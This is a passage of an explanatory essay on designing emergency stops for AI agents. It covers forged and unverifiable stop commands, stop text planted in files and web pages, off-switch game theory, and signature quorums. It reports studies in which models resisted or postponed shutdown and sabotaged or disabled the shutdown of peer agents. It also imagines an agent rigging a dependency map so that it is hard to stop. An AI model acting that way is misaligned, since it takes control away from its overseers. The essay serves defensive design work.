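The monitor needs a limit too, because an attacker could trigger thousands of alarms by planting suspicious text on a popular website. Above the limit, it could put the flagged sessions into restricted mode and page an operator. If it ignored those alarms instead, a large group of misbehaving agents could continue.

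Two officers, or a thief with two of their keys, could also shut down the provider without a third approval by stopping its three models one by one. Stopping a second model should therefore count as stopping the whole provider.

### A stop with the wrong label

An attacker could also label a large stop as a small one. The command might describe its target as one customer when that customer is a reseller through which 3,000 other businesses use the model. It might instead target a login service that every customer needs. If the program that executes stop commands doesn't check the label, one operator's key is enough to authorize the large stop.

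The program should work out the scope itself. It can expand the target into a list of affected sessions and customers, add up their traffic and look up how many approvals that requires. Each approver's device should show the total, and the signature should cover the list. An operator who expects to stop one business and sees 3,001 has a good chance of noticing the problem, unless the attacker also controls the screen, as Bybit's attackers did.

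The list may be out of date by the time the program acts, particularly if an agent is starting copies of itself. Rejecting the command because the numbers no longer match would let that agent escape. The program should immediately stop everything on the signed list, then ask for approval to stop the rest.

The count also depends on a map of which customers and services rely on which others. An intruder who edited the map could make a large stop look small. An AI agent trying to stay in operation might make the whole provider appear to depend on its session, so that stopping it would require three officers instead of one operator. The provider should deny agents access to the map, require two approvals to change it and regularly compare it with actual traffic.

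The scope of a stop can also grow without an attacker. Anthropic had to cut off every user to carry out the government's narrower June order. A company with an accurate count could tell the official how many people such an order would actually affect.

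## AI models that receive a stop command they cannot verify

A provider's software can check the signatures on a stop command before cutting off a customer. But a stop command can also reach the model directly, as a sentence in a chat, an email or a file, and the model usually cannot check who wrote it. If the model obeys, anyone who can put text in front of it can cause a false stop, but if it ignores the command, a genuine stop may fail.

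### Stopping a model or asking it to stop

An operator doesn't need the model's cooperation to end the process that runs a refund agent or to revoke its payment credentials, but typing "stop now" works only if the model complies. A button labelled "Stop" could work either way, and the person pressing it may not know which.

A language model is badly suited to checking a signature itself, because that takes exact arithmetic on numbers more than 70 digits long. Unless it has a tool to check signatures, it has to judge a message by its wording and where it appears. The software around the model usually marks which text came from the developer, the user, or a tool such as a web browser. Those marks help against a forged email, but not against an attacker who has taken over the user's account.

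### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules but is firmer about shutdown. Claude may object to a stop command from someone with legitimate authority over it, but should not resist through deception or sabotage. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, it should withdraw its help and become passive, but it should still not resist being shut down.

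The constitution also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Requests to be more careful need less scrutiny than requests to unlock something, which seems to favour obeying an unverified stop. However, Claude should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not as orders. A refund agent following these rules would probably obey a stop typed by its user, but would only take note of a customer's email saying that all agents must halt.

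OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. Quoted text and tool results have no authority by default. The 2025 versions also tell models not to evade shutdown and require a "shutdown timer" for autonomous work, meaning a time or condition at which the model must stop or get fresh approval. The timer doesn't rely on a stop message that someone could forge or block, but it still depends on the model's cooperation if only the model keeps track of it.

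Neither text guarantees behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the constitution.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines why a robot might let a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to stop it.

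Suppose an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 30% chance of costing 10. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average ($7 - 3$), and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting is worth 7, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. If $U$ is the action's value, then

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0),$$

so a robot that trusts the human's judgement never loses by waiting.

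If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $p$, waiting is worth only $7 - 10p$, and the robot does better by acting at once when $p$ is above 30%. A robot that is certain the action is good does better by ignoring a human who ever makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting tradeoff, in which too much certainty weakens the robot's reason to accept a stop and too much uncertainty makes the robot inefficient.

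In the original game, the human knows how good the action is. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. They found that under the best strategy the robot may then avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. For example, a refund agent might know that payments that look wrong on the operator's screen belong to a harmless test. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer to the human less.

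Letting a real agent ignore a stop command when it knows better would be risky, because an agent that wrongly believes it knows better would ignore the command too. The result is better taken as a reason to show operators more of what their agents see.

None of these games includes a forger. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human send the robot a message and shows that the human has no incentive to lie. That result doesn't cover a forger, who does have an incentive to lie.

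### When obeying is worth the risk

The simplest policy is for the model to halt on any plausible stop command. A halted agent can usually resume later, and railway engineers made the same argument for letting trains accept unauthenticated emergency stops. Requiring proof also gives a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from its developers', an excuse to continue. It can always find something suspicious about a message, and its operators can't easily tell an excuse from honest doubt.

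Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this problem in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted stop requests into recordings of coding agents at work and asked seven models to respond. The models could have the software around them check each request's signature. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the models failed to comply in 3.6% of responses, and in 38.6% of those failures they called the request suspicious. Most of these came from one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, and few of them used the signature check, which would have shown whether the request was genuine. An automated classifier assigned these reasons from what the models wrote, so they don't establish the models' real motives. Training against malicious text could produce the same suspicion in a model with no wish to avoid shutdown.

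Whether obeying pays depends on how many stop messages are forged. If the share is $q$, ignoring a genuine stop costs $L$ and obeying a forged one costs $C$, then obeying is cheaper when

$$qC < (1-q)L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{L}{L + C}.$$

In the earlier example of the refund agents at night, ignoring a genuine stop costs $50,000 by morning and obeying a forged one costs $20,000, so obeying is cheaper on average until about 71% of messages are forged. The agents could also pause while they ask an operator to confirm the message. We assume here that the answer takes half an hour and that the pause costs $1,000 if the message was forged.

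| Share of stop messages that are forged | Average cost of obeying | Average cost of ignoring | Average cost of pausing to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000 | $45,000 | $100 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $25,000 | $500 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $5,000 | $900 |
| 99% | $19,800 | $500 | $990 |

Pausing has the smallest expected loss until about 98% of the messages are forged. This calculation treats the share of forged messages as fixed, but attackers who learn that the agents obey unverified messages have a reason to forge more.

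Halting can also do damage. If an agent stops after sending a refund but before recording it, the next agent may pay the customer twice. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave both copies unusable. The reversibility argument is therefore much stronger for an agent that stops between tasks than for one that stops mid-task.

### Stops planted in files

Biyani and colleagues also ran their tests without any signature check. They sent the agent six kinds of stop request, including one that reported a human overseer's emergency halt. They then planted the overseer's message in files and query results that the agent read during its task, where obeying it would be a mistake.

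| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Failed to obey, all six requests | Failed to obey the overseer's halt | Obeyed the planted halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |

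Biyani and colleagues conclude that without a way to check the source, agents trade one failure for the other. The first and last columns mostly support this, but they compare different messages. With identical wording, Fable 5 obeyed 96% of the direct requests and only one of the planted ones, and Kimi and DeepSeek also did well on both. Some models can apparently infer a good deal from where a message appears. However, each model received only about 50 direct requests and 32 planted ones, and a determined attacker would write a better forgery.

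Whether every refusal was a failure is also debatable. Fable 5 did not obey 70% of the messages saying that it had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text to process) and must stop. These messages arrived unauthenticated at the end of a terminal's output, so a model that follows Anthropic's constitution might reasonably treat them as information rather than as commands.

### Stop text on web pages

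Some researchers have tried to stop agents by exploiting their tendency to obey text they read. A website's owner can't switch off a stranger's agent that is harvesting personal data from the site, but can add text telling it to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how well this works.

Researchers gave web agents 550 malicious requests covering eight kinds of harm, from harassment to scanning a site for security holes. The second page each agent visited contained one of four texts. The first was a bare command to stop, and the second was a legal warning that cited computer-misuse laws. The third was a string that an optimization method called GCG had tuned to trigger refusals. The fourth, AutoGuard, was the best text found by an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate.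 The researchers also tested the texts on 250 harmless tasks to see whether legitimate agents would keep working.

| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted, average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Bare command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| GCG | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The middle column covers several models and leaves out runs in which the agent refused before it saw the text. Lee and colleagues tested harmless tasks on only one model, GPT-5.2, and ran each combination once. Still, the bare command stopped nearly all legitimate agents, an effect too large to be chance. Lee and colleagues liken this to a denial-of-service attack.

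AutoGuard halted 98% of runs by a version of Grok-4.3 that could read images, while the average across all four texts was only 8.9% on Gemma4. When the agent's own instructions told it to ignore stop messages on web pages, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4% and the bare command's to 7.7%. Anyone running a malicious agent can add such an instruction, so planted text is least effective against the people it is meant to stop. These rates are also optimistic, because every agent in the test loaded the page containing the text, which a real agent might never visit.

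The harmless tasks matter more for the refund company. If its agents obeyed any unverified stop command on a page, a customer could disable one by writing the command into a refund request. Training agents to ignore such text protects against this, but also makes it harder for an outsider to stop them if they go wrong.

### When agents protect one another

A stop command may also have to pass through other agents, for example when one agent supervises several others and relays the operator's orders. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Knecht, Schaller and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents would interfere with another agent's shutdown. According to the Financial Express, the 17 models tested committed sabotage in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

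According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the agents only had to explore their environment, so the researchers could rule out an unfinished task as the motive for sabotage. Sabotage was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked permanent. Forbidding sabotage made it less common but did not eliminate it. Agents sabotaged less often when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger.

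Giving the agents an unrelated task nearly eliminated the behaviour, so the 38.3% probably overstates how often busy agents would interfere. But the rate rose again when the task triggered the shutdown, which is closer to the position of a supervising agent that has to carry out a stop command. Describing shutdowns as routine also reduced sabotage considerably, which is another reason to hold regular drills. The experiments took place in controlled environments and don't show that agents could defeat a well-protected shutdown mechanism.

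*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models disabled shutdown processes to protect another agent after being told only about their past dealings with it. The rate of this behavior reached 99% when the other agent was cooperative.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) shows theoretically that agents that would each accept human intervention on their own can resist it as a group once they take account of one another's choices, which is a reason not to rely on each agent's willingness to stop. A company that tests its refund agents one at a time could miss this resistance. It should at least make sure that a stop command reaches every agent directly, not through another agent.

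### Pausing to ask, or stopping one action

If a stop command is genuine, an agent that pauses to ask about it does little harm, because the payments have already halted. The agent has to ask through a contact that the company set in advance, and it needs a rule for when nobody answers. At the earlier odds for five people at night, nobody answers 3.1% of the time. If the agents then stay halted until morning, the average cost of a forged message rises from $1,000 to about $1,600.

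An attacker could still send a new forgery every half hour and keep the agents paused all night. After the first false alarm, the company could have the agents report further unsigned messages from the same source without pausing. Operators would then have to sign their stop commands, which they should be doing anyway.

A narrower response is to halt only the disputed action. If the agents receive an unverified message that refunds in euros are going to the wrong customers, they could hold those refunds and continue with the rest. This would reduce the harm from a forged message. But the fault might be wider than the sender realized, and an agent could read the message as narrowly as possible in order to keep working. The company should therefore decide beforehand which actions an unverified message can suspend, starting with those that are hardest to undo.

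### Letting other software check the signature

In tests by Biyani and colleagues, most models obeyed shutdown requests more often when they had access to a signature check. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate of failing to obey fell from 47.5% to 11.7%, and Fable 5's fell from 23% to zero. DeepSeek's rose slightly, from 6.7% to 8.5%. The check may not account for all of the improvement, because the models given access to it were also told how to respond to a shutdown request and reminded that the request was signed.

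The models did not have to use the check. GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed almost every stop command but received a verified result in only 6.9% of its Terminal-Bench responses, so a forger who claimed that a message was signed could probably have stopped it. The benchmark tests contained only genuine signatures, so they don't show how much the check reduces false stops.

Models sometimes failed to stop even after the command was verified. In tests based on recorded sessions with real developers, the models failed to obey only 1.4% of the time, but 60.8% of those failures came after the check had confirmed the signature. In a test on other coding tasks, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not submitted its finished work.

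The refund company can avoid both problems by putting a separate program between the agents and the payment system. The program checks the signature, the epoch and the sender's authority before the model sees the command. If the command is valid, the program immediately blocks new payments and tells the model that it has 60 seconds to finish or undo any payment already in progress. When the 60 seconds are up, the program revokes the agent's credentials and ends the process, even if the model argues or asks for a delay.

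Only the grace period depends on the model, and it makes a half-finished payment less likely. If the payments in progress are the danger, the signed command can set the period to zero. The agents must not have access to the program or its list of keys.

The Financial Express reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on September 18, 2026, calling for recommendations on emergency shutdown of frontier models and for ongoing independent checks that the mechanisms work. For a company like this one, a useful check would include an agent instructed to ignore every stop message. If that agent can still send a payment after the 60 seconds, the program has failed, even if the ordinary agents behave well.

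## What the cases share: safety, liveness and the size of a stop quorum

A separate program can halt the refund agents without the model's cooperation, but the company still has to decide how many keyholders must sign the command. Other systems require anything from one person to nine of twelve. The DNS root key and the IACR election key are not used to stop anything, so for them the table gives the harm from misusing the key.

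| Case | Who approves | Harm of a false stop | Time available | What happens on silence | Failure observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket destruct command | One safety officer | Loss of the rocket | Seconds | The rocket flies on | Officials ended a normal flight because of faulty ground equipment, 2017 |
| Train emergency stop | One control centre | Delay, sometimes danger to passengers | Seconds | The train continues by default | Forged radio signals halted about 20 trains in Poland, 2023 |
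| Certificate revocation | The certificate authority | A website goes offline | Hours | Most software connects anyway | DigiNotar could not list its fraudulent certificates, 2011 |
| DNS root key | Three of seven officers | Forged answers for any domain | Weeks | Lookups fail once signatures expire | A safe jammed, 2020 |
| IACR election | All three trustees | Secret reading of votes | Days | No result | One lost key voided the election, 2025 |
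| Cryptocurrency pause | From one guardian to nine of 12 council members | Customers can't reach their money | Minutes | The theft continues | Binance could not quickly revoke a permission, 2026 |
| Cloud kill switch | One or two engineers | An outage for customers | Minutes | The fault continues | A kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare, 2025 |
| Licensed AI chips (proposed) | A quorum of licence signers | A halted data centre | Hours to months | The chips halt | None, because nobody has deployed them |
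| OpenAI's most serious alerts | Safety, security and research teams | A repeated evaluation | 30 minutes | Automatic stop planned | Staff misjudged earlier alerts, 2026 |
| Text telling a model to stop | Anyone who can write to it | Lost or half-finished work | Depends on the task | The agent runs on | Several models obeyed planted messages, 2026 |

In most of these cases the system keeps running if nobody acts, so a stop fails if an approver is absent or a message is blocked. Designers tend to require more approvers when misuse would do more harm, but they can require fewer when time is short. For example, a single officer can destroy an expensive rocket because there is no time to ask anyone else.

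### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists describe a similar tension with two terms that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made both ideas precise by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. However far a run has gone, it can still continue in a way that satisfies a liveness property.

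"The refund agents never halt without an authorized command" is a safety property, and a false stop violates it at a particular moment. "Every stop order eventually leads to a halt" is a liveness property. The terms are awkward here because agents that ignore a stop order and keep paying the wrong customers violate liveness, but most people would call them unsafe.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone, the first by agents that can never halt and the second by agents that halt permanently at startup. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property, so engineers can check the two parts separately.

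A requirement to halt becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. If every stop order must lead to a halt within ten minutes, the failure is final once ten minutes pass without a halt. Liveness alone is too weak for an emergency stop, because agents that halted a week after the order would satisfy it.

### When keyholders can't be sure of agreeing

Suppose seven keyholders must choose between "stop" and "continue", and all who reach a decision must reach the same one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic procedure, meaning one without random choices, can guarantee a decision if even one participant might silently drop out. The proof assumes that messages can take any length of time, that participants have no synchronized clocks and that nobody can tell a participant who has dropped out from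 a slow one. The result holds even though the proof also assumes that every message arrives intact and nobody lies.

The proof begins by showing that some starting position leaves the outcome open. The procedure always produces "continue" if all seven keyholders want to continue and "stop" if all seven want to stop. If every starting position had a fixed outcome, then switching the keyholders from "continue" to "stop" one at a time would flip the outcome at some particular person, say the fourth. But the fourth keyholder might drop out before sending anything. The other six could not tell the positions before and after that switch apart, so they would decide the same way in both, which contradicts the flip.

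Fischer and colleagues then show that whenever the outcome is still open, the network can time the delivery of the oldest waiting message so that the outcome stays open. By repeating this, the network can deliver every message and still prevent a decision forever.

Real keyholders are unlikely to be that unlucky. Fischer and colleagues say the result does not make the problem unsolvable in practice, and suggest more realistic assumptions about timing or a procedure that finishes with probability 1. Expiring licences and OpenAI's 30-minute rule both rely on clocks, which the proof excludes. But a missed deadline doesn't show whether a silent person is unreachable or just slow. Whoever sets the limit has to choose in advance whether silence means stop or continue, and accept that the choice will sometimes be wrong.

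A simple stop command avoids the problem because the keyholders never have to agree on "continue". The agents run until enough signatures arrive, and then they halt.

### Three signatures for a stop

Let $n$ be the number of keyholders, and suppose that up to $f$ of them may be dishonest or absent. If a stop command needs $f$ signatures or fewer, the dishonest keyholders can issue one by themselves, so it needs at least $f + 1$. The remaining $n - f$ keyholders must also be able to reach that number without the others:

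$$f + 1 \le n - f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge 2f + 1.$$

With seven keyholders, of whom up to two may be faulty, three signatures are enough to ensure that at least one signer is honest. They don't show that most keyholders support the stop, since two dishonest keyholders need to mislead only one honest one.

By the same formula, IACR would need a three-of-five rule to keep its original protection against two trustees colluding. Clive Robinson suggested this rule in a comment on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025).

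### Five signatures for a restart

Restart commands can conflict. After a stop, one group of keyholders might sign "restart all 400 agents" while another signs "restart agents 51–400 only". If both commands are valid, some agents may act on one and some on the other.

To prevent this, the company can number each decision and have honest keyholders sign only one command per number. Two groups of $q$ signers drawn from $n$ keyholders have at least $2q - n$ members in common. If that is more than $f$, at least one shared member is honest and would have refused to sign both commands. The quorum must also be small enough to assemble when $f$ keyholders are missing:

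$$2q - n > f \quad \text{and} \quad q \le n - f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{n+f}{2} < q \le n - f.$$

A suitable $q$ exists only if $n > 3f$. With seven keyholders, two of them faulty, $q$ must be more than 4.5 and no more than 5, so a restart needs five signatures. Four would be too few, because two groups of four might share only one person, who could dishonestly sign both commands.

| Keyholders | Faulty keyholders tolerated | Signatures for a stop | Signatures for a restart |
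|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The three-of-five rule considered earlier is therefore too weak for restarts if even one of the five might be dishonest.

In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) derived the larger quorum for servers that store signed data. A faulty server can't alter a signed message without detection, but it can hide one, such as the revocation of a stolen key. Suppose the refund agents fetch stop commands from seven servers, two of which may hide them. If the company stores each command on five servers and each agent checks five, the two groups share at least three servers, at least one of which is honest and has the command.

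A quorum of five prevents two conflicting restarts, but if the keyholders split four to three, neither command gets five signatures. PBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on an order of operations even when some are malicious, handles such deadlocks by starting a new round with a new leader. With seven computers, it needs five votes for a decision and three requests to change the leader (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025, *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*). The new leader first collects reports from five members, so that the group doesn't contradict a decision that has already passed. The company's keyholders would need a similar procedure, with the agents staying halted in the meantime.

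With the odds given earlier of reaching each keyholder at night, the company would fail to gather three of seven 23% of the time and five of seven 77% of the time, so a restart would usually have to wait until morning.

### A council with two thresholds

ZKsync, a family of networks connected to Ethereum, already uses a smaller quorum for a short stop than for a long one. Under ZK Nation's *Schedule 3*, three of the eight members of its security council can freeze the system for 12 hours. Freezing it for seven days takes six members, and so does lifting a freeze early. These numbers match the table's for eight keyholders, though ZKsync doesn't present them as the result of this calculation.

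The council had 12 members until voters approved a reduction in April 2026. The ZKsync Security Council's proposal (2026) kept the short-freeze threshold at three because the action should need a minimum number of people "regardless of council size". This fits the theory, since $f + 1$ depends on how many dishonest members the designers expect, not on the size of the council. The proposal kept the other emergency thresholds at 75%, so fewer absent members can now block those actions. For an early unfreeze, the number fell from four to three.

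Under ZK Nation's *Schedule 2*, anyone may unfreeze the system once a freeze expires, so a stop can end even if the signers do nothing more. *Schedule 2* still requires nine signatures for a seven-day freeze, but the council now has eight members, so someone following that page in an emergency could not collect the number it requires.

### Why order matters for a restart

If an agent receives the same stop command twice, the second copy changes nothing. Two different stop commands also have the same combined effect in either order. But order matters between a stop and a restart. The keyholders might approve a restart after fixing one fault, just as an operator finds another and sends a new stop. If agents obeyed whichever message arrived last, those that received the stop last would halt and the others would run.

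The CALM theorem explains the difference. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein, 2019) illustrates it with two tasks for a group of computers. The first is detecting a deadlock, in which programs are stuck waiting for each other in a loop. A computer that finds such a loop can report it at once, because further information can't make the loop disappear. The second is deleting data that no program refers to any more. A computer has to hear from all the others before it deletes the data, because one overlooked reference would make the deletion a mistake.

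Deadlock detection is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them. According to the theorem, computers can produce consistent results without coordination if and only if their task is monotonic. A stop is monotonic because an agent that has three valid signatures will still have them whatever arrives later. A restart is more like deleting data, because it depends on no other stop being unresolved.

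*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem beyond the restricted class of database queries that the original proof covered. One example is an election with three voters and two candidates. After two votes for the same candidate, anyone can announce the winner without waiting for the third. But declaring with finality that nobody has won would require closing the polls, an irrevocable commitment that the computers may have to coordinate. Similarly, keyholders who approve a restart have to settle which stops it covers.

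Epoch numbers only partly solve the problem of the two crossing messages, because an agent that receives the restart first will reject the new stop as out of date. The 2019 paper describes a better approach, used for an online shopping cart. The customer's checkout message lists every earlier change to the cart, and each server waits until it has them all.

The company's restart command could similarly list the stops it lifts. Any other stop would still keep an agent halted, whether the stop arrived before or after the restart command. The agents would have to remember the list and accept unlisted stops from earlier epochs, so an attacker who had intercepted one could release it months later and halt them.

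### What counting faulty keyholders leaves out

These quorum sizes work only if no more than $f$ keyholders are faulty, and nobody can know that in advance. Frank and colleagues criticize this way of counting because it treats every member as equally likely to fail and guarantees nothing if more than $f$ fail. It also hides differences between groups that tolerate the same number of faults. Groups of four and five both tolerate one faulty member, but if each member has a 1% chance of being faulty, adding the fifth reduces the chance of conflicting decisions from 0.06% to 0.001%. The chance that the group can't decide rises only from 0.06% to 0.10%.

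Another of their calculations doesn't apply to stop keys. In a group of 100 computers that each have a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that five chosen at random are all faulty is one in ten billion. But a thief uses whichever keys they have stolen, not a random selection. If each of 100 keys has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief has at least five is about 0.34%.

The simple count also counts a stolen key as an absent keyholder, even though the rightful owner can usually still sign with it. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) distinguishes members who might do anything from those who might approve conflicting decisions but won't block progress. By its formula, an eight-of-ten rule tolerates two of the first kind and three of the second.

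Malkhi and Reiter also allow for keyholders who fail together. The designer lists the groups of keyholders that one event could compromise, instead of counting individuals. Suppose the seven keyholders work in three offices, and an intruder might take over any one of them. The company can require signatures from two offices for a stop, which still works if the third is compromised or cut off. For restarts, the company needs four offices, three of which must approve, because $n > 3f$ now applies to offices instead of people.

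Deception is harder to fit into the theory. A designer could count deceived keyholders as faulty, but a false display like the one at Bybit might then raise $f$ from zero to seven. Coercion causes a similar problem, because an official with power over the whole company can threaten as many keyholders as the rule requires.

Keyholders can also be honest and well protected but still make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they let the ExploitGym run continue in June 2026. Asking more people with the same information might well have produced the same answer. Mistaken keyholders can block a necessary stop by refusing to sign, which takes five of them under a three-of-seven rule but only three under a five-of-seven rule.
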